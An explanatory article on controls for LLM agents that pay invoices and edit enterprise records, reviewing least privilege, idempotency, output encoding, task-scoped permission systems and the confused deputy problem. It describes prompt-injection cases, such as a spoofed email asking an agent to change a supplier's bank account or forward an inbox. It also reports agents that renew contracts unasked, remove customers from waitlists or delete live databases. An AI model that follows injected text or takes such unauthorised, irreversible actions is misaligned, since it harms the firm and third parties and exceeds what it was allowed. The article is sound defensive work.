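# Minimal permissions, idempotency and output encoding as controls for LLM agents that act on enterprise systems

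## How an agent acts on a company's systems

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. Companies connect agents to their mail, accounts and customer records, where the agents pay invoices, change entries and send messages. Three older software engineering controls limit the damage an agent can do there. Minimal permissions restrict what the agent may do, idempotency makes a repeated action count only once, and output encoding makes the next program treat the agent's text as data.

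A chatbot drafts a letter and a person decides whether to send it, whereas an agent sends the letter itself. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national security agencies, makes the same distinction between generative AI, which produces content for people to use, and agents, which plan and act without needing a person to step in.

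It is hard to measure how often agents act on systems, but the trend is fairly clearly upward. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools and sorted them by whether they read, analyse or change something. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. A download does not prove that an agent ever called the tool, and software development accounts for 90% of downloads. Tools that move money are a small category, but Stein describes it as fast-growing and high-stakes.

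### An accounts-payable agent

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads the supplier's email, looks up the matching purchase order, pays an invoice for 4,200 euros, updates the supplier's record, and posts a note to a web dashboard that the finance team keeps open in a browser. The agent does this with five tools, which are functions it may call to read or change something outside the model.

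| Tool | What it does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | Fetches messages from the invoice mailbox | Nothing |
| `find_order` | Queries the orders database | Nothing |
| `pay_invoice` | Sends a payment request to the bank's service | 4,200 euros gone from the account |
| `update_supplier` | Writes to the supplier database | A changed record |
| `post_note` | Adds text to the dashboard | A note that browsers display |

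OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent handle the same invoice workflow. An employee notices odd details and asks someone. Conventional software, which has processed invoices for decades, applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent can interpret the invoice and related letters, choose among its tools, and continue when the information is incomplete. That last ability is the reason to use an agent, but it also creates risk, because an agent may continue in cases where the employee would have asked and the software would have stopped.

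### One payment, from request to result

A clerk types a request to pay the invoices that arrived this morning. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, puts that request into the model's input with the company's standing instructions and a definition of each tool. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic presented in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* as an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and software. An MCP server offers a set of tools, and a client in the harness fetches the list of tools and sends calls to the server.

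Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool definition contains a name, a description in plain language, and a schema that sets out the arguments a call takes and their types. The model works from that text. It has no connection to the bank and no means of opening one; all it can do is write. After it has called `read_email` and `find_order` and the harness has added their results to its input, it writes out a structured call, roughly like this:

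```json
{"name": "pay_invoice",
 "arguments": {"supplier": "S-118", "invoice": "INV-2071",
               "amount": 4200, "currency": "EUR"}}
```

The harness extracts the call from the model's output, checks that the arguments fit the schema, and either runs the call or refuses it. A company can add a rule or a person at this point. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human be able to deny any call and that confirmation prompts appear before operations run. Because the specification uses "should" rather than "must", it allows an agent to work overnight with nobody watching. A gateway between the harness and the server can also refuse calls. According to the July release post from Model Context Protocol (2026), each call over the web now carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can authorise it without parsing the rest of the message.

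If the call passes, the software attaches a credential, which is a token, key or password that the bank's service accepts as proof of authority. OpenAI advises companies to keep long-lived credentials out of the model's context (the text the model works from). This is sensible because anything in the context can turn up in the output. Keeping the key out of the context protects it from theft but does very little to prevent misuse, because the software attaches the same key to whichever payment call the model writes next.

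The bank's service has a valid key and a well-formed request for 4,200 euros, but it has neither the clerk's words nor the email that prompted the payment. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) build their review, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, around this gap. The person who asked, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may be four separate parties, and a valid credential only lets the service recognise the caller. Surapani and colleagues argue that software should decide at each call whether this caller should make this payment for this clerk, because a single broad grant at the start of the session would leave that question open.

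The money then moves. This is the side effect, a lasting change outside the model that nothing later in the loop reverses automatically. The service sends a response, and the harness adds it to the model's input as text ("payment accepted", with a reference number). From that input, the model generates its next call or a closing message to the clerk.

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients should pass a tool's execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. The specification's example is a departure date in the past, where retrying with a corrected date is the right response. But these errors also include "API failures" in general, and a payment may have gone through even when the tool returns a failure message.

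### An attacker's email, a bad inference and a lost reply

The clerk's request, the supplier's email, the order record and the bank's response all reach the model as text in its input. Prompt injection exploits this by using text in the input to get the agent to follow someone else's instructions. Suppose a stranger writes to the invoice mailbox in the supplier's name, says the supplier has changed banks, and asks for the new account number to go on file before the next payment. The agent has tools for changing the record and for paying. Surapani and colleagues point out that the agent has permission to read the inbox and that outsiders can use the same inbox to supply instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance gives a similar example, in which phishing emails cause a mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

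*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is hard to protect an agent by telling it to ignore instructions in emails. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from adjusting its task to what it finds. An agent asked to summarise an issue in a software tracker may discover that the issue depends on another one and reasonably decide to summarise both. Even a tool's documentation is outside text that changes what the agent does. The paper distinguishes these changes from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it moves the task, and says that current agents cannot reliably establish where an instruction came from. The problem is acute for the invoice agent, because an invoice is itself a request from an outsider to send money somewhere.

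How often such attacks succeed outside laboratories is less certain. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, and its August 2026 list for language-model applications puts prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that it would not make the top ten by raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may be right, but the counts would look the same if few attackers had tried. OWASP's practical advice applies in either case. It recommends assuming that the model will at some point follow the wrong instructions, and constraining what it may do and what its outputs can reach.

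An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. Even if the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a real case with lower stakes, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had wanted a booking but had approved neither step, and the agent could not undo the removal. Stein cites more serious cases, including production agents that mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Without tools for irreversible actions, these agents' bad judgement would have produced only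 faulty text.

The remaining source of harm is a failed connection, which involves neither malice nor poor judgement. The harness sends the payment request, the bank pays the 4,200 euros, and the connection drops before the response gets back. The harness records a timeout, just as it would if the request had never arrived. The model then receives the timeout error. If it calls `pay_invoice` again, which is a natural response to an error, the supplier may receive 8,400 euros for one invoice. If it gives up and the first request was lost, the supplier receives nothing. A better model does not help much, because its input does not show whether the bank has paid.

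### What the controls decide

Each control answers a different question about a tool call.

Minimal permissions limit what an agent can call and which data it can act on. If an agent that processes invoices has no permission to change bank details, it cannot change a supplier's account number, even if it follows instructions in a stranger's email. Idempotency ensures that repeating a call has no further effect. The harness sends an identifier with each payment and reuses it when retrying after a timeout, so a bank that has already processed the payment can detect the duplicate and not pay again. Output encoding controls how the next program interprets the text inside a call. If an agent writes a dashboard note that quotes a supplier's email and the quoted line contains a script, encoding makes the browser display the script instead of running it.

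Attackers, model errors and network faults do not each have a single matching control. An attacker can exploit a missing permission limit and a missing encoding step in the same email. A model can pay twice without any network fault because it has lost track of the first payment. Some harm also gets past all three controls. For example, an attacker whom the company has already accepted as a supplier can send a false invoice for a real order. The agent then makes a permitted payment, only once, and describes it on the dashboard in properly encoded text. The controls limit which calls can take effect and how, but they do not establish that a given call was a good idea.

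All three controls are much older than language models. Minimal permissions come from operating-system protection, where the designers of shared computers had to keep one user's programs away from another user's files. Idempotency as a control comes from distributed systems, in which programs on separate machines exchange messages over networks that sometimes lose or repeat them. Output encoding comes from web security, where sites have to display text that strangers typed. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* still refers developers to the organisation's general standard for verifying application security for the details. The controls do not always transfer directly to agents. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can state the permissions in advance, whereas an agent is given its job in a sentence, and the next sentence may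 change it.

OWASP calls two of the failures excessive agency and improper output handling. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the first as the weakness that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model go wrong. It traces the weakness to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. The standard example is an assistant that only needs to summarise email but has a mail tool that can also send it. Improper output handling is the failure to check and treat a model's output before passing it to another component, such as a browser, a database or a command shell. In the 2025 list, excessive agency is LLM06 and improper output handling is LLM05. In the 2026 list, as given in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, excessive agency has risen to third place and improper output handling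 is tenth. OWASP (2026) weighed the new ranking against thousands of recorded incidents as well as expert opinion.

Improper output handling and excessive agency overlap, although OWASP lists them separately. In one of OWASP's examples of improper output handling, a user asks a chat feature for a database query that deletes every table, and the application runs the query the model writes. Checking the query before running it would prevent the loss, but so would a read-only database account, which is the remedy for excessive agency.

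No entry on the 2026 list is named after duplicate payments. The closest, unbounded consumption, covers excessive use of the model and the resulting bills. OpenAI's failure class "runaway or cascading execution" is closer, since it covers repeated actions that disrupt services or create cost, but "runaway" poorly describes one extra transfer of 4,200 euros after a dropped connection.

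## Least privilege: what the minimum is and how it is worked out

Minimal permissions are based on the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) stated it as a design rule for shared computers: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reprints the page for a computer security course. The rule limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to audit after someone misuses a privilege. Neither reason depends on an attacker, so the rule also covers an agent's own mistakes.

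A company can give an agent a permission it doesn't need (an over-grant) or withhold one it does need (an under-grant). People quickly notice an under-grant, such as a payment job with no access to the orders database, because the task stops. An over-grant, such as the power to change supplier records during a job that only pays, causes no visible problem until something misuses it. Saltzer and Schroeder based a second rule, fail-safe defaults, on this difference. Under this rule, a system starts from no access and lists what to permit. A mistake in that list tends to refuse something, and someone complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow something, which normal use may never reveal. They also asked for complete mediation, a check on every access to every object. For an agent, that means an enforcement point, code outside the model that allows or refuses each tool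 call.

Several other controls resemble least privilege but do different jobs. A sandbox keeps the code an agent runs from reaching the rest of the machine or the network. But even in a flawless sandbox, an agent with a payment tool can still pay the wrong supplier, because the company has to leave that route open for the agent to be useful. Human approval requires a person to judge an action before it happens. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls this a "prescript", a rule someone must follow before access so that a person can consider the need. Approval applies to one use of a permission, whereas least privilege determines which permissions the agent has. Separation of privilege requires two keys, which different people or programs can hold. If the bank requires both the agent's request and the treasurer's signature for payments above 10,000 euros, the agent cannot make those payments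 alone.

OWASP has added a newer term, "least agency". Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announced a risk list with separate entries for tool misuse and for abuse of identity and privilege. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, least agency means granting an agent only the minimum autonomy. Resilient Cyber's *owasp top 10 for agentic applications* lists it beside least privilege for tools, so the two are evidently meant to differ. For example, two agents may have the same privilege, to pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros. If one watches the mailbox and pays whatever it judges to be due, it has far more agency than one that pays when a clerk names the invoice.

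### Where a company can narrow a permission

Permission to pay invoices is too broad to define the minimum an agent needs. Software can narrow it at five levels, which the invoice agent illustrates.

| Level | What the software decides | A setting for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tool definitions reach the model | `update_supplier` is absent during a payment run |
| Current step | Whether the agent may call a tool now | `pay_invoice` opens only after `find_order` returns a match |
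| Arguments | Which values a call may contain | Supplier S-118, invoice INV-2071, at most 4,200 euros |
| Returned data | How much of a result reaches the model | The order's amount and status, without other suppliers' bank details |
| Sub-agent | What a helper agent receives | A helper that reads attachments gets `read_email` and nothing else |

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, focus on which tools an agent can see and when. They treat every visible tool as temporary authority. If an agent that only summarises email can see tools for forwarding or deleting messages while it reads an attacker's email, safety depends entirely on the model not using them.

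In this design, each tool has a contract that lists the facts it requires, the facts it establishes, its risk level and any authorisation it needs. The software may show a medium-risk or high-risk tool only when all the tool's required facts and authorisation facts have been established and the tool lies on a lowest-scoring path to the goal. Each medium-risk step adds a penalty of 1 to a path's score and each high-risk step adds 4, multiplied by a number the operator chooses. At the default multiplier of 2, a safe path scores lower than one with a single high-risk step, even if the safe path is up to seven steps longer. The penalties help when a safe path exists, but an agent that has to pay an invoice has no harmless way to do it, so the control that matters is the authorisation fact, perhaps `payee_confirmed`.

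Hiding a tool works only if the harness also refuses calls to hidden tools, since a model can write the name of a tool it was never shown. Hiding tools also doesn't protect against bad arguments to the tools that remain available, because a transfer of 42,000 euros uses the same tool as a transfer of 4,200. Iyer and Babu reasonably exclude bad arguments from their guarantee, but for payments that leaves out most of what can go wrong.

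In their review, Surapani and colleagues count low-risk reads among the calls that need authorisation. Limits on returned data are easy to overlook because a read changes nothing, but a model cannot copy a bank account number into a message if the number never entered its input. They also hold that authority should only shrink as one agent hands work to a sub-agent. A sub-agent that reads attachments is the part of the system most exposed to hostile text, so it especially should not be able to make payments.

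### Role ceilings and permission hierarchies

A person can fill in that table by hand for one known job. The task is harder when a clerk describes a new job in ordinary language and the software has to work out the minimum permissions from that description.

The crudest solution is for a company to list every permission a department's work may require and make that list the limit for every agent in the department. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, explains that companies settled for this with human staff because adjusting a person's permissions for each task takes time and coordination. Its one advantage is that no email can alter the limit, but it gives the same permissions to an agent that checks an order and an agent that pays for it.

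*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) fits an agent's permissions to its plan. The system builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a user allow one application to act on their account at another service without giving it the password. OAuth divides access to a service into scopes, and the service's documentation lists the methods (functions) that each scope allows. MiniScope uses these lists to arrange the scopes in a hierarchy. If scope B allows every method that scope A allows, MiniScope places B above A and treats it as more sensitive. Scope names don't reliably show this order. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events sounds broader than the scopes for reading public events or the user's own events, but it allows fewer methods than either.

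The agent then submits a plan, which is a list of intended calls. Each scope has a weight equal to the number of methods it opens, and a solver looks for the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers every call in the plan.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can allow more methods than choosing scopes for all the calls together. Suppose scope A covers call 1 and allows four methods, scope B covers call 2 and allows four others, and scope C covers both calls and allows five. Choosing call by call gives A and B, which allow eight methods, while the solver selects C. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 methods are available through more than one path in the hierarchy.

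If the plan needs scopes the user has not yet granted, MiniScope prompts the user for them. The user can allow a scope once, for the session or always, or can refuse it. A checker then compares every call with the granted scopes and attaches the real credential only if the call passes. All of this adds 1 to 6% to the agent's running time, not counting the time the user takes to answer.

Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to choose the scopes, given the plan and the full list of methods each scope allows. GPT-5's choices allowed 3 to 12% more methods than the solver's on average, and the weakest open model's choices allowed more than twice as many as the solver's in tasks that spanned several applications. Newer models would probably do better, but there is little reason to use one when a solver can find the exact answer with very little computation.

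In commercial products, the solver found six connectors with more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 methods, but its advertised actions needed only 32. The extra methods included changing and deleting mail, although the interface offered only reading. Someone chose a broad scope when setting up the product, so the excess access did not depend on a model error.

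MiniScope computes the minimum permissions for a plan written by the agent's model. Zhu and colleagues describe an email that tells the agent to delete the message after replying. If the model adds deletion to the plan, the solver computes the smallest permission that includes it. Protection then depends on the user questioning why the agent is requesting full access to Gmail. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the system asked for confirmation on 18 to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Scopes also limit only which methods the agent can call, not the arguments it passes, so a granted payment scope covers any amount to any payee.

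### Permissions derived from the text of the task

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang et al., 2026) argues that finer scopes would not close this gap. A scope permits an operator, such as "transfer", but a user wants a specific operation, which is the operator with its values, such as "transfer 100 dollars to Bob". Scopes with limits, such as "transfer up to 500 dollars", would have to be defined for every combination of payee, amount and date. They would still permit too much, because an agent told to pay 100 dollars could pay 499. Sometimes the right value is not known in advance, as in "Pay a quarter of my Citi balance from my Chase account", where the amount depends on the balance that Citi returns.

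In the PAuth system, each service determines from the user's words which call to accept. For example, the task might be to pay a quarter of the Citi balance from Chase if the balance is above 1,000 dollars.

1. The user signs the task text, so the agent cannot change it, and the agent forwards it to both banks.
2. At Chase, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Chase never runs this program.
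3. Ordinary code extracts the part that determines the Chase payment. The result, called a slice, specifies a transfer to the user's Citi account of the Citi balance divided by four, on condition that the balance exceeds 1,000.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 in an envelope, which holds the value together with the expression that produced it and carries Citi's signature.
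5. The agent sends Chase a payment of 300 with the envelope attached. Chase's software verifies the signature, confirms that 1,200 exceeds 1,000, computes 300 and accepts. A payment of 301, or of 300 to anyone else, leads to a question to the user.

The language model is used only in step 2, where it reads only the signed task and the tool definitions. If its program still breaks the grammar after two more attempts, the service authorises nothing.

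Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 adversarial calls that changed amounts or payees, used tools the task did not need, or skipped a condition. PAuth let all 100 tasks through without asking the user. It stopped all 634 calls to ask the user for approval, so a user who approves carelessly could still let a bad call through.

The tasks in that result had been edited. In their original wording, from a public benchmark, only 71 of the 100 passed without a question. One original task was to "check and update" next month's rent, and the edited version states that the rent should be 1,200. The result shows what is possible with precise instructions, but someone has to supply the missing details. Sharma and colleagues propose that the agent first look up missing values, then write them into the task with highlighting and have the user sign the new text.

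Even precise text can leave a gap that carries over into the translation. In one banking task, the user wants to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The slice that Sharma and colleagues print picks the first incoming payment of 10.00 among the ten most recent transactions and refunds its sender. It does not check whether the sender is a friend, so a stranger who had just sent 10.00 could get the refund. The 634 adversarial calls would not reveal this because they tested departures from the slice.

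For the invoice agent, the bank's slice might require a payment to S-118 of the amount `find_order` returns for INV-2071. This works well because the company's orders database is the proper authority on what it ordered, but it works badly if the amount comes from the supplier's email. The mail service can sign a statement that the message contains the figure 4,200, but it cannot confirm that the company owes that amount. Every participating service also has to read the text of the task and run a language model on it, at an average cost of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task in the tests. A company that cannot persuade its bank to do this could put a trusted proxy in front of the bank's ordinary interface, but the guarantee would then depend on the proxy.

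### Rules a model drafts and a solver checks

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the check between the agent and its tools and leaves the outside services unchanged. A policy is a list of rules, each of which names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and may set conditions on the arguments, including comparisons, lists of accepted values and text patterns. Progent tries the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, by default it returns an explanation to the model so that the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

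Suppose the clerk writes "pay INV-2071 from supplier S-118 if it matches the order". In simplified notation, a first policy could be:

```text
allow find_order  when invoice == "INV-2071"
allow pay_invoice when invoice == "INV-2071" and supplier == "S-118"
```

A language model drafts this policy from the clerk's request and the tool definitions, before the agent has read anything from outside. The draft can only be as specific as the request. The clerk did not state an amount, so the payment rule does not yet limit how much can be paid.

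In Progent, a model decides after each tool call whether the policy might need an update, without seeing the call's result. If it decides yes, it reads the result and proposes new rules. For example, if `find_order` returns 4,200 euros, the model might propose adding `amount == 4200` to the payment rule. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied, then checks whether the new policy allows only calls the old one already allowed. Formally, it tests whether *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*, where *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows. The update in this example passes the test, so Progent classifies it as a narrowing and applies it automatically.

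Suppose the email about a new bank account leads the model that proposes policy updates to add a rule allowing `update_supplier`. The solver finds a call that the new policy allows and the old one did not, so the change is an expansion and needs approval. Replacing one permission with another also counts as an expansion, even if the total number of permitted calls falls. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can shrink but not grow, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

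The operator chooses whether the software rejects every expansion, accepts every expansion, follows rules for each tool, or asks a person. In tests on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks with injected instructions, only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review. In most of the experiments, though, the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. Attacks still succeeded far less often than without Progent. That protection came from reasonable rules, which a model drafted and the software enforced exactly, rather than from monotonic confinement, which restricts nothing when every expansion is approved automatically.

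A company can add its own fixed rules, such as one forbidding any payment above 10,000 euros. Progent applies these before the rules for the task, and no later rule can override them. When several agents work together, Progent can apply one policy to the whole group or a separate policy to each sub-agent. Shi and colleagues recommend separate policies for agents with different users or very different levels of permission.

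### Noyan's measurement of over-grant and under-grant

None of this shows how close a method comes to the true minimum across many ordinary tasks. Noyan has made the most direct attempt to measure this, using data from Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, which describes 600 synthetic tasks for a fictional company with six departments. A language model wrote the tasks and, in a separate pass, labelled which of 15 permissions each one needed. Human reviewers checked 60 tasks and agreed closely with the labels, scoring 0.967 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but only after they had settled their disagreements.

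Each permission has a risk weight. Four permissions weigh 3, eight weigh 2 and three weigh 1, so an agent that holds all fifteen has an exposure of 12 + 16 + 3 = 31. Noyan measures a method by the share of this exposure it removes.

For example, the finance department might ask an agent to "look up the order for INV-2071 and tell me whether the invoice matches". We assume this task needs only `database_read`, which has a weight of 3. The department's ceiling has a weight of 19 and evidently leaves out `http_request`, the permission to call web addresses. Noyan's figures imply that `http_request` also has a weight of 3.

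| What the agent receives | Weight | Share of 31 removed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen permissions | 31 | 0% | Task works, with 28 over-granted |
| The finance ceiling | 19 | 38.7% | Task works, with 16 over-granted |
| `database_read` and `http_request` | 6 | 80.6% | Task works, with 3 over-granted |
| `database_read` | 3 | 90.3% | Task works, with nothing over-granted |
| No permissions | 0 | 100% | Task fails |

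Noyan acknowledges that an agent that can do nothing gets the best score on this measure, and says the measure has to be read together with the rate of under-grants.

The study trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model that predates the chatbot era, on 500 of the tasks to predict the permissions each task needed from its description, and tested it on the other 100. Role ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the exposure, and ceilings and the classifier together removed 84.4%. But the classifier alone denied at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks, and the two together did so in 23%.

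The classifier accounted for most of the gain, removing 84.2% by itself. The ceilings' extra 0.2 points were a loss, because they came from two tasks in which the ceiling removed a permission the task required. The baseline also inflates the reduction, since few companies give every agent every permission. Among agents that already had a role ceiling, the classifier still removed 78.3% of what was left.

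The classifier granted permissions with an average weight of 4.89 per task, of which 0.53 was over-grant. The tasks therefore needed at least 4.36 on average, so a perfect grant would have removed at most about 86% of the 31. The classifier could reduce exposure only slightly further, and its remaining problem is that it breaks a fifth of the tasks.

Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for deployment that required fewer than 10% of tasks to be under-granted and precision to be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over the fifteen permissions. No setting met both conditions. The recommended setting reached a precision of 0.915 but under-granted too many tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model given six examples, reduced under-grants to 10% at its loosest setting, but its precision fell to 0.697. Replacing the classifier's decision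 on external email with a fixed list reduced under-grants to 18%, which was a larger improvement than adjusting its thresholds produced. The remaining under-grants were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, so no similar fix would remove them.

Noyan also tried three fixed rules against dangerous combinations, such as removing web access from an agent that can read the database. When applied after the classifier, these rules removed no permissions. With the classifier bypassed, they cut the ceilings of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6% and blocked 6 to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions, but their department's ceiling included both. Checking for these combinations only when the agent tries to use the second permission should avoid this, but Noyan has not tested it.

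The figures may not hold in a real company. The tasks and labels both come from one policy document, the same six departments appear in training and testing, and no task description is written to mislead the classifier. Noyan says that a poisoned description would make it grant too many permissions. Permissions are also set only per tool, so the measure does not distinguish a payment of 4,200 euros from one of 42,000. The study makes a good case that tasks need far fewer permissions than roles allow, but a finance department using the classifier would still need someone to handle one task in five.

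### When a model writes the limits on a model

Every method here except the role ceiling uses a language model at some step between the sentence and the permission. A company limits its agent because the agent's model can misread text and follow strangers' instructions, yet these methods have a similar model write the limits, from text that strangers may have influenced. Zhu and colleagues object to systems like Progent on the grounds that a policy model can hallucinate even when all its input is trustworthy, and that telling it to respect least privilege does not guarantee that it will. The objection also applies to MiniScope, since its solver minimises a plan that an untrusted model wrote.

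Progent's solver does not resolve the objection either, because a bad rule still leads to a bad outcome when it is enforced exactly. The solver proves that new rules allow no more than the old ones, but it cannot prove that the old ones were minimal, since no formula defines what paying an invoice requires.

A better reply is to restrict what the policy-writing model reads. Progent drafts its first policy from the user's request alone, PAuth translates only signed text, and Noyan's classifier works from the task description. An attacker who controls the supplier's email controls none of these inputs, which removes the most worrying part of the circularity. The model can still make ordinary errors, but in a system that denies by default, many of them only block legitimate actions. Sharma and colleagues rely on this when they argue that a mistranslation would hardly ever match an attacker's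 payee and amount. They are probably right about random errors, but their argument is weaker for vague conditions like the one in the refund, which an attacker could try to satisfy.

The reply also assumes that trusted text exists and contains enough information to set the policy. Zhu and colleagues do not trust all of a user's prompt, because people paste web pages and customers' messages into it. An agent that starts work whenever an invoice arrives has no request from a clerk. The closest thing it has to a task description is the supplier's untrusted email, so the policy has to come from somewhere else.

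Templates can define the minimum permissions for a task. A person writes a rule once with blanks, such as "pay supplier X for invoice Y, up to the amount on the matching order", and ordinary code fills the blanks from the orders database. This avoids the circularity of using a model to set a model's limits. Templates look like much the best choice for accounts payable, where the same job comes up hundreds of times a month and justifies spending a morning on the rule. Progent's fixed rules can hold such a template. Templates are inflexible, however, and would be useless for an assistant that gets a different request every hour.

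All three of the recent systems fall back on user confirmation for what templates leave out, so they depend on a person's attention. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people can check a stream of tool calls and the values in them, and expect them to turn on automatic approval. A person can manage six expansions in a hundred updates, but probably can't manage confirming half of all requests, which is near the upper end of MiniScope's simulation.

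Confirmation also has to come through a channel that the attacker cannot write to. Iyer and Babu explicitly require that only trusted components, such as a confirmation step or a verification tool, establish an authorisation fact. When they let injected text forge such a fact, the protection failed. In their benchmark, `read_email` is a trusted component because it sets `recipient_confirmed` from verified metadata and ignores the message body. That is defensible, but a developer who later changed the tool to take the address from the body would undo the guarantee, even if the agent's permissions stayed the same.

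### Open-ended tasks and general tools

The task "Find out why S-118 is unhappy and put it right" has no minimum set of permissions when the clerk types it, because the cause may be a late payment, a wrong address or a quarrel with the warehouse, and each needs different permissions. Noyan's method fixes the permissions before work starts, so they have to be a guess. Progent can widen them as the agent learns more, but the need to widen them, whether legitimate or injected, then comes from something the agent has read.

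Shi and colleagues use such a case as their main example. A user tells the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, and the first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary to Slack, so the policy has to expand. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox, which would require a second expansion. To approve the first expansion and refuse the second, a person has to understand how they differ. The difference is fairly clear in this example, but an attacker would try to obscure it.

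These jobs are best split in two. The agent investigates with read permissions only and reports that invoice INV-2071 is unpaid. The clerk then issues a second task to pay that invoice, which is specific enough for any of the methods above to derive a tight permission limit. This interrupts the clerk one more time, at the point where the agent would otherwise start making changes based on what it has read.

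General tools make permissions hard to limit even when the task is clear. If `run_query`, a tool that accepts any database command, replaces `find_order`, hiding or showing the tool becomes an all-or-nothing choice, and a scope that permits it permits everything the database account can do. Rules on arguments barely help, because the argument is a small program. A pattern that accepts only commands beginning with `SELECT` blocks simple deletions, but it still allows a command that lists every supplier's bank details, and in some databases a `SELECT` can call a function that changes data.

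Noyan's results show a mild version of this. The permission `database_read` accounted for 34% of the risk in the classifier's remaining over-grants. Noyan blames the permission more than the classifier, because one label covers both harmless and sensitive data, and proposes splitting it by sensitivity. Without that split, even a better classifier would have to grant or deny access to both kinds of data together.

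The remedy for `run_query` is to replace it with a few narrow tools, such as `find_order`, which takes only an invoice number. If an analyst's agent does need free queries, the database should enforce the limit through an account that can only read, and only from tables or views without bank details. The database then refuses any forbidden command however it is worded, and nobody has to judge the text of a query in advance. Tools that click on a screen are even harder to restrict, because a click carries only a position and its meaning depends on what is displayed there. Shi and colleagues leave such agents out of Progent's scope and suggest confining clicks to a region of the screen, which would keep an agent inside the accounting program but would not control which buttons it presses there.

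## Whose authority the agent uses

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but a service also needs to check whom the agent is acting for. The invoice agent may be allowed to make payments when the person instructing it is not, and the instruction may actually have come from a stranger's email. A program is called a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its own authority for a person who lacks that authority.

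### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes a compiler that let users name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the records.

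The user had no right to change the billing file, but the operating system never checked the user's rights. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the operators' licence, with no way to specify which one it was using for each file. *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, attributes the error to ambient authority, which applies to whatever a program does without the program having to select it.

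Hardy explains that checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files exposed, while banning the whole directory would block people with legitimate access to it. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file.

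The invoice agent resembles the compiler in that it reads suppliers' emails while holding the firm's bank credential, and an email can supply an account number much as the Tymshare user supplied a file name. The bank then checks only whether the firm may pay that account. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content gains the user's authority. The agent is at greater risk than the compiler, which treated the user's text only as a file name, because an email can also get the agent to make a payment that nobody had planned.

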